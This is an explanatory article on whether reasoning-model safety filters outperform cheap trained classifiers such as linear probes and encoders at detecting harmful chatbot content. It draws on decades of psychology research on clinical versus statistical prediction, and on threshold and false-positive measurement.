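# When reasoning models lose to simple trained classifiers in harmful-content detection

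## What does a safety filter decide, and how is it scored?

A safety filter is a program that reads a message to or from an AI chatbot and labels it harmful or harmless before the message goes any further. Some filters are small classifiers, trained on labelled examples, that return a score in a single pass. Others are reasoning models, which are language models that read a written policy, work through the case in text and then give a verdict. Reasoning models cost far more to run, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the extra reasoning sometimes leads to worse decisions.

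Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network without the password, and the chatbot replies with a list of steps. A filter can judge the request alone or together with the reply. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) treats each item as a prompt with an optional response and gives it three yes-or-no labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the chatbot complied, and whether the response is harmful. Here all three are yes. If the chatbot had declined and suggested asking the neighbour, the request would still count as harmful but the other two labels would be no, and a filter that reacts only to the topic would wrongly label the refusal harmful.

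AI companies run filters on their own products. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that automated classifiers check every request to its Claude Fable models, including content the user didn't type, such as files and search results. When a classifier flags a request about offensive cybersecurity or much of biology, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Firms that build on other companies' models also need filters but have smaller budgets. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) mention banking chatbots and airline customer service in *Do Encoders Suffice?*

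Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. But in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) consider current training methods too weak to rely on alone, because attackers keep finding ways around them. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI says it treats filters as a layer on top of that training.

The safety layer can also catch harmless requests. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this would sometimes happen, though the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later it revised the biology safeguards, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. By then, the founder of a company that routes requests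 between models had told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

### Four designs

The cheapest design is the linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe takes these numbers from one layer of the model and forms a weighted sum. In the basic version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the activations of token *j* form a vector *x*ⱼ, and training on labelled examples supplies a weight vector *w* and a constant *b*. For a text of *n* tokens the result is

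score = σ( (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n* + *b* ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the filter acts. The chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. Google has put probes of this general family into Gemini. A recent relative, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built at Reflection AI, replaces the plain weighted sum with a small recurrent network. It produces a new score at every token and raises an alert at the first one above the threshold.

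A small encoder is a language model that classifies text without generating any, and it needs no access to another model's internals. It processes the whole text at once, so it can interpret each token using the tokens before and after it, and condenses the result into a single vector. A linear layer then turns that vector into a verdict. Na's encoder has 395 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and three such layers, one for each label in the Wi-Fi example.

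Many widely used filters are larger language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to answer with one word or a short fixed label. The model takes in the message, computes probabilities for the next token, and outputs the label. Meta's Llama Guard 3 generates "safe" or "unsafe". *DARWIN* (2026) explains that, with Google's ShieldGemma, evaluators compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and take the larger. *TRACE* (2026) lists label-generating filters from NVIDIA and, for 17 languages, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2.

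The reasoning model takes two inputs, the content and a policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the standard example. A gaming forum could write a page of rules about posts that discuss cheating and submit it with each post. The model would return a chain of thought (its written intermediate steps) followed by a decision. If the rules worked badly, the forum could rewrite them without retraining the model. OpenAI says a conventional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy"; it has to infer the policy from examples that people labelled under it.

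This flexibility takes more computation, because a language model needs a further pass for every token it writes. If the chain has *T* tokens, Na estimates that a reasoning filter uses at least (*T* + 1) times as much compute as a single-pass filter, multiplied by the ratio of the two models' sizes. With a chain of about a hundred tokens, it uses at least a hundred times as much. OpenAI has spent as much as 16% of total compute on safety reasoning in some of its launches. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that screens all traffic with a linear probe and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger check, which adds roughly 1% to compute overall.

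### Two differences, often confused

A policy-reading model differs from a linear probe in at least two ways. It writes out reasoning before it answers, and it works from instructions instead of having learned the task from labelled examples. A developer can choose these two features separately, though people tend to treat them as one when they speak of "reasoning against classifiers".

| | Trained on labelled examples of the task | Given only instructions or a policy |
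|---|---|---|
| **Answers at once** | Linear probe; small encoder; one-word language model | General language model told to reply in one word |
| **Reasons first** | GuardReasoner | Reasoning model that reads a written policy |

The four designs occupy two diagonally opposite corners of the table, but filters exist in the other two corners as well. GuardReasoner is a filter that its developers fine-tuned on 127,465 examples, each with labels and written reasoning that leads to them. Anyone can also ask a general-purpose chatbot to reply with only "Safe" or "Unsafe".

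Some systems are hard to place in the table. OpenAI developed the approach behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks, so the model has learned from labels. But it has not learned from labels under the particular policy that a new developer writes, so it belongs in the right-hand column. Classifiers can also learn from written rules indirectly, as Anthropic's do when they are fitted to synthetic examples generated from a list of rules. The row depends on whether the text comes before the verdict. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which its makers present as a reasoning filter, can give a risk decision and then an explanation. The tests in *DARWIN* use only the decision, and in that mode the filter answers at once.

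An experiment may vary one difference or both, which changes what its result means. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the GuardReasoner corpus, once to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and once to write only the verdict, using the same data, optimiser and schedule. This is a same-base comparison, so any difference in accuracy between the two versions is due to the reasoning. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations of training and reasoning. They used a Llama model fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data and several general models without such training, each with reasoning on and off.

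Jeon and colleagues compare fine-tuned encoders with general models prompted to act as judges. A bank choosing between two products may need that comparison, but the models differ in training, architecture and size all at once. The results therefore can't show whether the judge models did better or worse because of how they answer or because they weren't trained on the task. The same caution applies to OpenAI's concession that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard, because those classifiers have examples that the reasoning model lacks and also skip the reasoning.

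### From a score to a decision

Probes and encoders produce a score directly, but the experimenter has to extract one from a model that writes its verdict. Chegini and colleagues stop the model just before the verdict word, read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe", and rescale them to add up to 1. When reasoning is on, they do this after the model finishes its chain of thought. Without a step like this, a prompted model returns only a decision, as the Gemini judges in the study by Kramár and colleagues did, and the operator can't set a threshold.

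The threshold is the score above which the filter blocks. Its effects are easiest to follow on an imaginary stream of one million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 harmless. The base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful, is therefore 0.1%. Four further measures describe what a filter does to this stream:

- Recall is the share of the 1,000 harmful messages that the filter blocks.
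- The false positive rate is the share of the 999,000 harmless messages that it blocks.
- Precision is the share of blocked messages that really are harmful.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, or 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It is high only when both are high.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter blocks 9,990 harmless messages. Recall doesn't affect this number because it is measured only on the 1,000 harmful messages.

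| False positive rate | Recall | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 50% | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 10% | 100 | 9,990 | 1.0% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 | 999 | 33.4% | 0.40 |

Even a filter with perfect recall would block about ten harmless messages for every harmful one at the 1% setting. Plain accuracy, the share of all messages labelled correctly, does not show this. A filter that blocks nothing would label about 99.9% of the stream correctly, compared with about 99.0% for the filter in the top row.

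Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate, but never lowers either. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives figures for the same filter, built on the encoder BERT, at two thresholds. At 0.48, its recall is 86%, its precision 93% and its F1 0.90. At 0.13, it catches every harmful item in the test, but precision falls to 63% and F1 to 0.77.

Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate. Those figures are consistent with a test set that was half harmful, which would imply false positive rates of about 6% and 59%. If the same error rates held on the million-message stream, the filter would catch 860 harmful messages at the threshold of 0.48 and block 59,940 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 93% to 1.4%, and F1 from 0.90 to 0.03. Recall and the false positive rate would stay the same, because each is calculated within one class of message. Since precision and F1 on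 a balanced benchmark don't carry over to live traffic, a high F1 is not good evidence that a filter is fit for use.

Chegini and colleagues argue that deployed classifiers often need a false positive rate below 1%, and Alfano and colleagues warn that a filter that blocks too many conversations makes the service unusable. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each sent one message a day, a 1% rate would block close to ten million harmless messages daily. Much lower rates are achievable. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured refusals on 0.05% of harmless queries, or about 500 per million.

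The right threshold depends on the messages being filtered. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not hold on another, and that on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful. To get a 1% false-positive rate, operators have to set the threshold on harmless messages like those the filter will receive.

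Because the threshold trades missed harmful items against blocked harmless ones, a filter can always improve its recall by blocking more. A fair comparison therefore holds one error rate fixed. The usual measure is recall at 1% false positives. Evaluators set each filter's threshold so that it blocks at most 1% of harmless items, then count the harmful items it catches. Psychologists who compared expert judgment with statistical formulas faced a similar problem decades earlier. For safety filters, the question is under what conditions a reasoning model catches fewer harmful messages than a trained classifier at the same false positive rate, or blocks more harmless ones at the same recall.

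## What happened when experts were tested against formulas?

Psychologists were comparing two ways of reaching a verdict about a person long before anyone built a safety filter. In clinical judgment, an expert reads the facts of a case and weighs them informally, as a parole board does when it reads a prisoner's file and talks it over. The actuarial method combines the facts with a fixed rule based on observed relations between facts and outcomes, so anyone who applies the rule to the same facts gets the same answer. For example, a clerk could count the favourable entries in the prisoner's file and look up how often earlier prisoners with that count broke parole.

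Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the existing comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). There were about 20, and in every one the formula matched or beat the experts. In a 1996 preface, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that the many later studies had "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way". That included ties as well as wins for the formula, and about half of the later results were ties.

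### What makes the test fair

Meehl set two conditions for a fair comparison, and restated them with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). The expert and the formula must use the same data, and the formula must be tested on cases that weren't used to build it.

Suppose a counsellor interviews a student before predicting her grades, while a formula uses only her test scores. If the counsellor's prediction is more accurate, the interview may be the reason. When both get the same information, the test compares only how they combine it into a prediction. That information can include human impressions, as long as someone records them in a form the formula can use.

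Formulas need to be tested on fresh cases because most get their weights from regression, which picks the weights that best fit the cases in hand, coincidences included. If *p* measures have no connection with an outcome, a regression on *n* people will still appear to explain, on average, *p*/(*n* − 1) of the variation in it. Six useless measures and 35 people give 6/34, or about 18%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one). On the next 35 people, the correlation would fall to around zero. Experts who have never seen the outcomes can't gain from these coincidences, so a test on the original cases gives the formula an unfair advantage. Researchers can hold some cases back for the test, or estimate statistically how far the correlation would shrink on new ones.

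### Three trials

Lewis Goldberg's trial, which he published in 1965, used the MMPI, a long true-or-false questionnaire that psychologists score on a set of scales. The task was to tell from a patient's scores whether the patient was psychotic (out of touch with reality) or neurotic (suffering from anxiety, obsessions or similar complaints). Goldberg worked out a range of rules from the scores and diagnoses of earlier patients. The best one used five scales, adding three and subtracting two:

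index = L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

L measures how often a patient gives implausibly virtuous answers. Pa measures paranoia, Sc measures schizophrenic symptoms, Hy measures hysteria, and Pt measures obsessive worry. An index of 45 or more indicates psychosis, and a lower index indicates neurosis.

Goldberg then applied the rule to 861 new patients from seven settings and had 29 judges sort the same profiles. Some of the judges were psychologists with long experience of the test, and others had little or none. The rule classified 70% of the patients correctly, while the judges averaged 62% and the best of them reached 67%. In three of the seven settings, the rule and the judges did about equally well.

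The rule may have done better because it had learned from diagnosed patients and the judges had not, so Goldberg and Leonard Rorer gave the judges practice profiles with the diagnosis on the back. After 4,000 practice judgments, still no judge had reached 70%. Answers were scored throughout against the hospital's own diagnosis, which is also a human judgment, so some of the rule's apparent mistakes may have been errors in the hospital's diagnosis.

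Leli and Filskov (1984) applied the same design to judging whether a patient's intelligence test scores pointed to progressive brain dysfunction. They derived a rule from one group of patients and tried it on another, where it classified 83% correctly. Inexperienced clinicians working from the same scores got 63% right, and experienced ones got 58%. Most such studies find a much smaller advantage for formulas.

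Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study tested experts' observations separately from their overall judgments. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that doctors at the time could do little to stop. For each slide, they coded nine features they considered relevant, then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had since died, so Einhorn knew how long each had lived. The overall ratings had almost no relation to survival. Einhorn then fitted formulas to the pathologists' codings and the survival times of the first 100 patients, and tested them on the other 93. The formulas predicted survival, though only modestly.

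The pathologists had therefore noticed and written down useful information that they failed to use in their overall ratings. The comparison slightly favored the formulas, however, because they had learned from survival times, whereas the pathologists had rated severity and received no feedback on who lived longest. Goldberg's practice rounds suggest that feedback would not have closed the gap, but they involved a different task and different experts.

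### Pooling the studies

Single trials can mislead, especially those remembered for striking results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) was the largest early attempt to pool the evidence. It covered 136 studies on human behaviour and health in which both an expert and a formula made predictions. The formula clearly did better in 63 studies, the expert clearly did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

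Goldberg's result is fairly close to that average, since 70% is 13% higher than 62%, but Leli and Filskov's is not. Grove and colleagues also looked for kinds of judgment in which experts did better, but formulas kept their advantage whatever the task, the judges' profession or experience, or the type of data. When the data included clinical interviews, the experts did relatively worse. Depending on the analysis, between 6% and 16% of the studies substantially favoured the expert. In a separate 1996 paper, Grove and Meehl could find nothing that the eight exceptions had in common. They attributed them to chance and to experts sometimes having more data than the formula.

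Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) considered only predictions by mental health practitioners and found 67 studies from 56 years of research. Formulas were somewhat more accurate overall, and the gain was 13% across the 48 estimates in the most rigorous set. This supports the earlier figure, but the two reviews are only partly independent because they cover much of the same literature. The size of the gain also varied with the type of prediction, the kind of formula and the amount of information available to the practitioners and the formulas.

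Hiring and university admissions provide a stricter test. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. They matched the information available to the experts and the formulas as closely as they could, and where an exact match wasn't possible, they allowed the experts to have more. They also corrected the regression results for shrinkage. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

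| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts'. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation each method explains, about 19% for the formula and 8% for the experts, so both leave most of a worker's later performance unexplained. The two methods tie in the last row, which combines faculty evaluations, examination results and degree completion, but the expert figure there is based on only 161 students.

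Before any correction, the formula has the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 individual samples, though often by a small margin. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, a formula's predictions of grades correlated 0.70 with the actual grades in a group of 89 students, and the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.69. In a second group, of 73 students, the correlations were 0.45 for the formula and 0.35 for the counsellors. The exception is a 1964 study of 38 students, in which the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

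These samples also show why formulas need to be tested on fresh cases. In a 1974 study of 35 workers, a regression on six kinds of measure reached a correlation of 0.78, against 0.35 for the assessors. Some of that lead must be illusory, because even six useless measures can appear predictive when a regression is fitted to only 35 people. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, although the experts didn't pull ahead on either. Other samples avoid this problem because the formula weighted every measure equally, so no weights had to be fitted. In one of these samples, with 270 people, the plain average correlated 0.31 with job performance, and the experts' overall judgment correlated 0.20.

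The most recent pooled evidence on human behaviour concerns reoffending. Many earlier reviews had concluded that structured tools predict it better than unaided judgment, but they had mostly compared results across separate studies, and much of the underlying research was old and weak. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, therefore included only studies that compared the two directly, and registered their plan in advance. They found 31 such studies with 45,673 risk judgments. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. The advantage remained after accounting for risk of bias, and it held across populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

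### Closer contests in medicine

Doctors have done better against formulas than psychologists and hiring managers have. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, examined 31 studies of 13 conditions, such as blood clots in the lung, ankle fractures and appendicitis. Every rule was tested on patients from a different time, place or setting than the patients used to develop it, which meets the fresh-cases condition. In 46 comparisons with doctors, no rule both missed a smaller share of disease cases and cleared more patients.

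In 36 comparisons, the doctors and the rule missed a similar share of ill patients, and in 9 of these the rule cleared more patients, which would have saved tests. The rule missed more ill patients in 8 other comparisons, and in the other 2 it missed fewer but flagged more people as ill. The paper attributes most of the differences to where each method sets its threshold.

The table gives three large emergency department studies of suspected lung clots as examples. Recall is the share of patients with a clot who were flagged, and the false positive rate is the same share among patients without one. The last column gives the share of cleared patients who did have a clot, which is the review's measure of missed disease.

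| Patients in study | Method | Recall | False positive rate | Clots among cleared patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,940 | Doctors | 69% | 30% | 3.1% |
| 7,940 | Wells score | 68% | 28% | 3.2% |
| 8,138 | Doctors | 71% | 31% | 3.0% |
| 8,138 | PERC rule | 96% | 75% | 1.3% |
| 2,477 | Doctors | 69% | 28% | 2.6% |
| 2,477 | Charlotte score | 36% | 11% | 4.2% |

The Wells score and the doctors perform almost equally well. The PERC rule clears a patient only when none of its warning signs is present, so it misses few clots but sends three quarters of the healthy patients for tests. The Charlotte score misses many clots but sends few healthy patients for tests. We can't tell from either result whether the rule or the doctors are better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones, because their false positive rates differ. The last column also makes large differences look small, because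 only 6% of the patients had a clot. The Charlotte score catches barely half as many clots as the doctors do, yet the share of clots among cleared patients rises only from 2.6% to 4.2%.

To avoid choosing a single threshold, medical researchers often report the area under the curve, or AUC. They plot recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the resulting line. The AUC is the probability that the method gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who later had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

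*Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024) systematically reviews 41 studies that tested statistical models directly against clinicians at predicting patients' outcomes. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. This means that in 100 random pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who didn't, the typical model would rank two more pairs correctly than the typical clinician. For both, the middle half of the AUCs ran from 0.62 to 0.81. Of 124 individual comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the model and 35 favoured the clinician.

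If those counts are sound, clinicians win 28% of the time, against 6% in the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues collected. But the review rated 39 of the 41 studies as having a high risk of bias. The 124 comparisons come from only 29 studies, so a single study with many models or outcomes can add many wins to one side. "No significant difference" can also mean that a study was too small to detect one. None of these problems obviously favours the clinicians, though, and the medians, which are nearly equal, don't depend on counting wins.

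The models were better calibrated than the doctors, though only four studies compared them on this. Calibration is how closely stated risks match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated doctor gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them will have the outcome. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because a doctor who doubled every estimate would still rank the patients in the same order.

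*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 34 studies with 33,657 patients, found a similar pattern, with a slightly larger lead for the scoring tools. Nine of the studies compared surgeons with tools on the risk of death around an operation, and in each, at least one tool ranked patients better than the surgeons did. Where tools were ahead, their AUC was higher by 0.05 on average. For complications, the tools did better in five studies and worse in two, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

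Surgeons also tended to overestimate the risk of death. In the largest of the nine studies, about 3% of the 5,099 patients died within 30 days. The surgeons' average estimate was 1.64 times the true rate, and the tool's was 1.30 times. The AUC was 0.73 for the surgeons and 0.78 for the tool. Surgeons may have been counting deaths after 30 days, or being cautious.

Several of the tools' wins look weaker on inspection. Researchers tested one tool on the same patients used to develop it, which breaks the fresh-cases condition. Another study tried many tools at once, so at least one was likely to beat the surgeons. One of those tools had an AUC of 0.72, below the senior surgeons' 0.79. The biggest gain, 0.13, came from a study of 30 written cases in which about two patients died, and an AUC based on two deaths is very unreliable.

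### How large is the advantage?

The medical reviews weaken the older conclusion but don't overturn it. Part of the explanation is probably that doctors have more information than the formulas. A doctor at the bedside sees how a patient breathes and moves, while a scoring tool uses a short list of entries. Yang and colleagues mention the impression a surgeon gets from the end of the bed, which no tool records. When a doctor with more information only ties with a formula, the formula may still be better at combining the information it has. But for a hospital choosing between the two, their equal performance matters more.

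Extra information can't be the whole explanation, because the experts in the hiring studies often had more of it too and still lost. The kind of information may also matter. An interviewer's impression of a candidate can be a poor guide to later work, and Grove and colleagues found that experts fared relatively worse with interview data. The sight of a patient struggling for breath is much more closely connected with what happens to that patient next.

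Experts can also influence some of the outcomes they predict. Clinicians in emergency departments have predicted admission to intensive care better than risk scores have, but they help decide who is admitted. Goldberg's judges saw only a sheet of scores and could not influence the outcome.

Formulas also vary in quality. In the surgical review, the two tools that did worse than surgeons at predicting complications had AUCs of 0.52 (hardly better than chance) and 0.62. A fixed rule can't make up for poor predictors, so we can't conclude much about formulas in general from one weak tool's results. Good results from one tool also don't mean that a hospital should trust whatever tool it has.

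In predicting human behaviour, formulas usually tie with experts or beat them modestly, and they rarely lose. In medicine they usually tie, but they lose often enough that a hospital would need to test the particular formula on its own patients. The gain of about 10% is an average over many kinds of task and measure, so it doesn't translate into a fixed number of extra correct decisions. A small difference in AUC also doesn't settle which method is better for a safety filter, because AUC covers every threshold, including ones that would block half of all harmless messages. Two filters with the same AUC can catch very different numbers of harmful messages when only 1% of harmless ones may be blocked.

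Moderation is more like Goldberg's trial than like bedside care, because a trained classifier and a reasoning model can receive exactly the same message and neither can influence whether it is harmful. If reasoning models combine facts the way human experts do, the psychological studies predict a tie or a small lead for the classifier on new messages of the kind it was trained on. Even a tie would be useful to know about, because the classifier is much cheaper to run.

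## Why do formulas beat experts, and do the reasons apply to reasoning models?

Psychologists have offered four main reasons why formulas beat experts. Experts apply their own standards inconsistently, give facts the wrong weight, seldom learn whether they were right, and trust their conclusions too much. The old trials comparing experts with formulas apply to safety filters only if language models share these weaknesses, and the evidence that they do varies by weakness.

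### Consistency

Unlike a formula, an expert may judge the same file more harshly after an alarming case or late on a Friday. This variation is unrelated to the outcome, so it lowers accuracy even when the expert's standards are sound.

Researchers can show the effect by building a model of an expert. They collect the expert's judgments on many cases, fit a regression that predicts those judgments from the facts, and then use the regression in the expert's place. The regression is fitted only to the expert's judgments, not to outcomes, yet it usually predicts the outcomes better than the expert does. Dawes gives several examples in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Goldberg built such models for the 29 judges in his MMPI trial, and 26 of the models were more accurate than the judges they were based on. When psychology students at the University of Illinois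 predicted other students' grades from ten measures, every one of them was less accurate than the model built from their own predictions.

Dawes knew of one published exception. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers classified 72% correctly. Goldberg reanalysed the data because many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat the officers they modelled. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have classified 80% of the firms correctly.

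The usual gain is modest. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 52 judgment tasks from 35 studies and found that the model outperformed the judge in 42 of them, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

The lens model equation separates inconsistency from the other ways in which a judge can go wrong. It builds on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who described judgment as looking at a hidden state of the world through a set of visible cues. For a parole board, the cues are the entries in the file and the hidden state is whether the prisoner will reoffend. The equation is

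r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for predicting them from the cues. It shows how predictable the outcomes are.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the best linear formula for predicting them from the cues. It shows how consistently the judge follows a fixed set of weights.
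- G is the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas. It equals 1 when the judge's weights match the ones that the outcomes call for.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the part of the judgments and the part of the outcomes that the linear formulas fail to explain.

Suppose a judge has G = 0.8, Rₑ = 0.6 and Rₛ = 0.7. The first term is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.34, which is the judge's total accuracy if C is 0. The model of the judge applies the same weights with perfect consistency, so its Rₛ is 1 and its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If C is 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.17, which raises the judge's accuracy to 0.51, above the model's. The two are equal when C is about 0.25. The judge would need a C above 0.46 to beat the best linear formula, which has an accuracy of 0.60.

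C measures valid knowledge that the linear formula misses. A counsellor may realise that poor grades are weak evidence about a student who worked nights but strong evidence about one who didn't. A weighted sum of separate facts can't express this, because it gives poor grades the same weight in both cases. If such insights are common and correct, the model of the judge loses useful knowledge along with the noise.

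Human experts seem rarely to have valid insights that a linear formula misses. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) divides judgments into random variation, a part that a linear formula can predict, and a stable remainder that might contain intuition. It reports that studies consistently find a connection with outcomes only for the linear part, so C is close to zero for people. We can't assume the same for a language model, but its written reasoning would have to produce a C well above zero to beat a formula.

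Language models also vary in their answers to the same input, because they usually pick each token partly at random. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models grade the same material three times and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a benchmark of chatbot conversations, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. The models were much more consistent when they graded summaries.

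Irrelevant details of a prompt can affect a model's answers even more than chance does. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked small open models whether a person or an AI had written a text. One of them, OLMo 2 before its chat training, labelled 89% of a set of chat messages as AI-written when the question listed the two options in one order, and none when the order was reversed.

Human consistency is a low standard, though. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, a 2025 paper on annotation, notes that people's judgments become less consistent as the number of cues grows, and that language models are often steadier annotators. An operator can also average several runs or make the model pick the most likely token every time. Averaging multiplies the cost, and neither method removes errors that recur in every run. Inconsistency is a weakness of reasoning models, but it is the easiest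 of the four to reduce and probably too small to determine whether they beat trained classifiers.

### Weighting

Experts could also lose because they give the facts the wrong weights, although the exact weights matter surprisingly little. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted parole violations in Illinois by giving each prisoner one point for each of 21 favourable factors he had. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

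Dawes tested equal weights on psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. In 1969 the faculty rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967. From each student's application, Dawes took a standard entrance examination score, the undergraduate grade average, and the selectivity of the student's college. He put these on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated 0.48 with the later faculty ratings, while the admissions committee's average rating correlated 0.19.

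The comparison is weaker than it looks. The committee changed its rating scale from year to year, so its correlation comes from only 23 of the 111 students, and the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The sample also includes only students the committee admitted, all of whom had received good ratings. Their ratings therefore varied little, which lowers any correlation with later performance.

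The same pattern appears in other studies, however. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared several ways of weighting the cues in five of them. For the random weights, they fixed only the direction of each cue, for example that higher grades count in an applicant's favour, and drew the sizes of the weights at random 10,000 times. In the last study, people estimated a value that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses according to size, shape and shade of grey. The table gives correlations with the true answer.

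| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

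Equal weights beat the judges in every row, and they beat the fitted regression in three of the four rows that report both. Regression needs a lot of data to find better weights, at least 15 or 20 cases per cue according to Dawes. The regression clearly won in the top row, where it had data on 861 patients.

Crude weights work because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree. Suppose *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated cues on the same scale. One judge uses *X* + 2*Y* and another uses 2*X* + *Y*, so they disagree about which cue is more important. The correlation between their scores is still (1×2 + 2×1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.8. If the cues are positively correlated, it is even higher.

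Dawes, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that random weights outperformed even the models of judges, though the two are roughly level in the table. The models therefore seem to succeed because the expert chooses the cues and the direction in which each one points, and the formula adds them up reliably, rather than because they capture the expert's sense of how much each cue matters. Dawes concluded that people are good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it.

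Slightly wrong weights, then, do little harm. Ignoring a strong cue or relying on a worthless one does much more harm, and Laubrock found language models doing both. The study used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half written by guests and half by paid writers who had never stayed there. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had to answer "Truthful" or "Deceptive". Laubrock also trained linear probes on the same models' activations, and another classifier on word frequencies alone.

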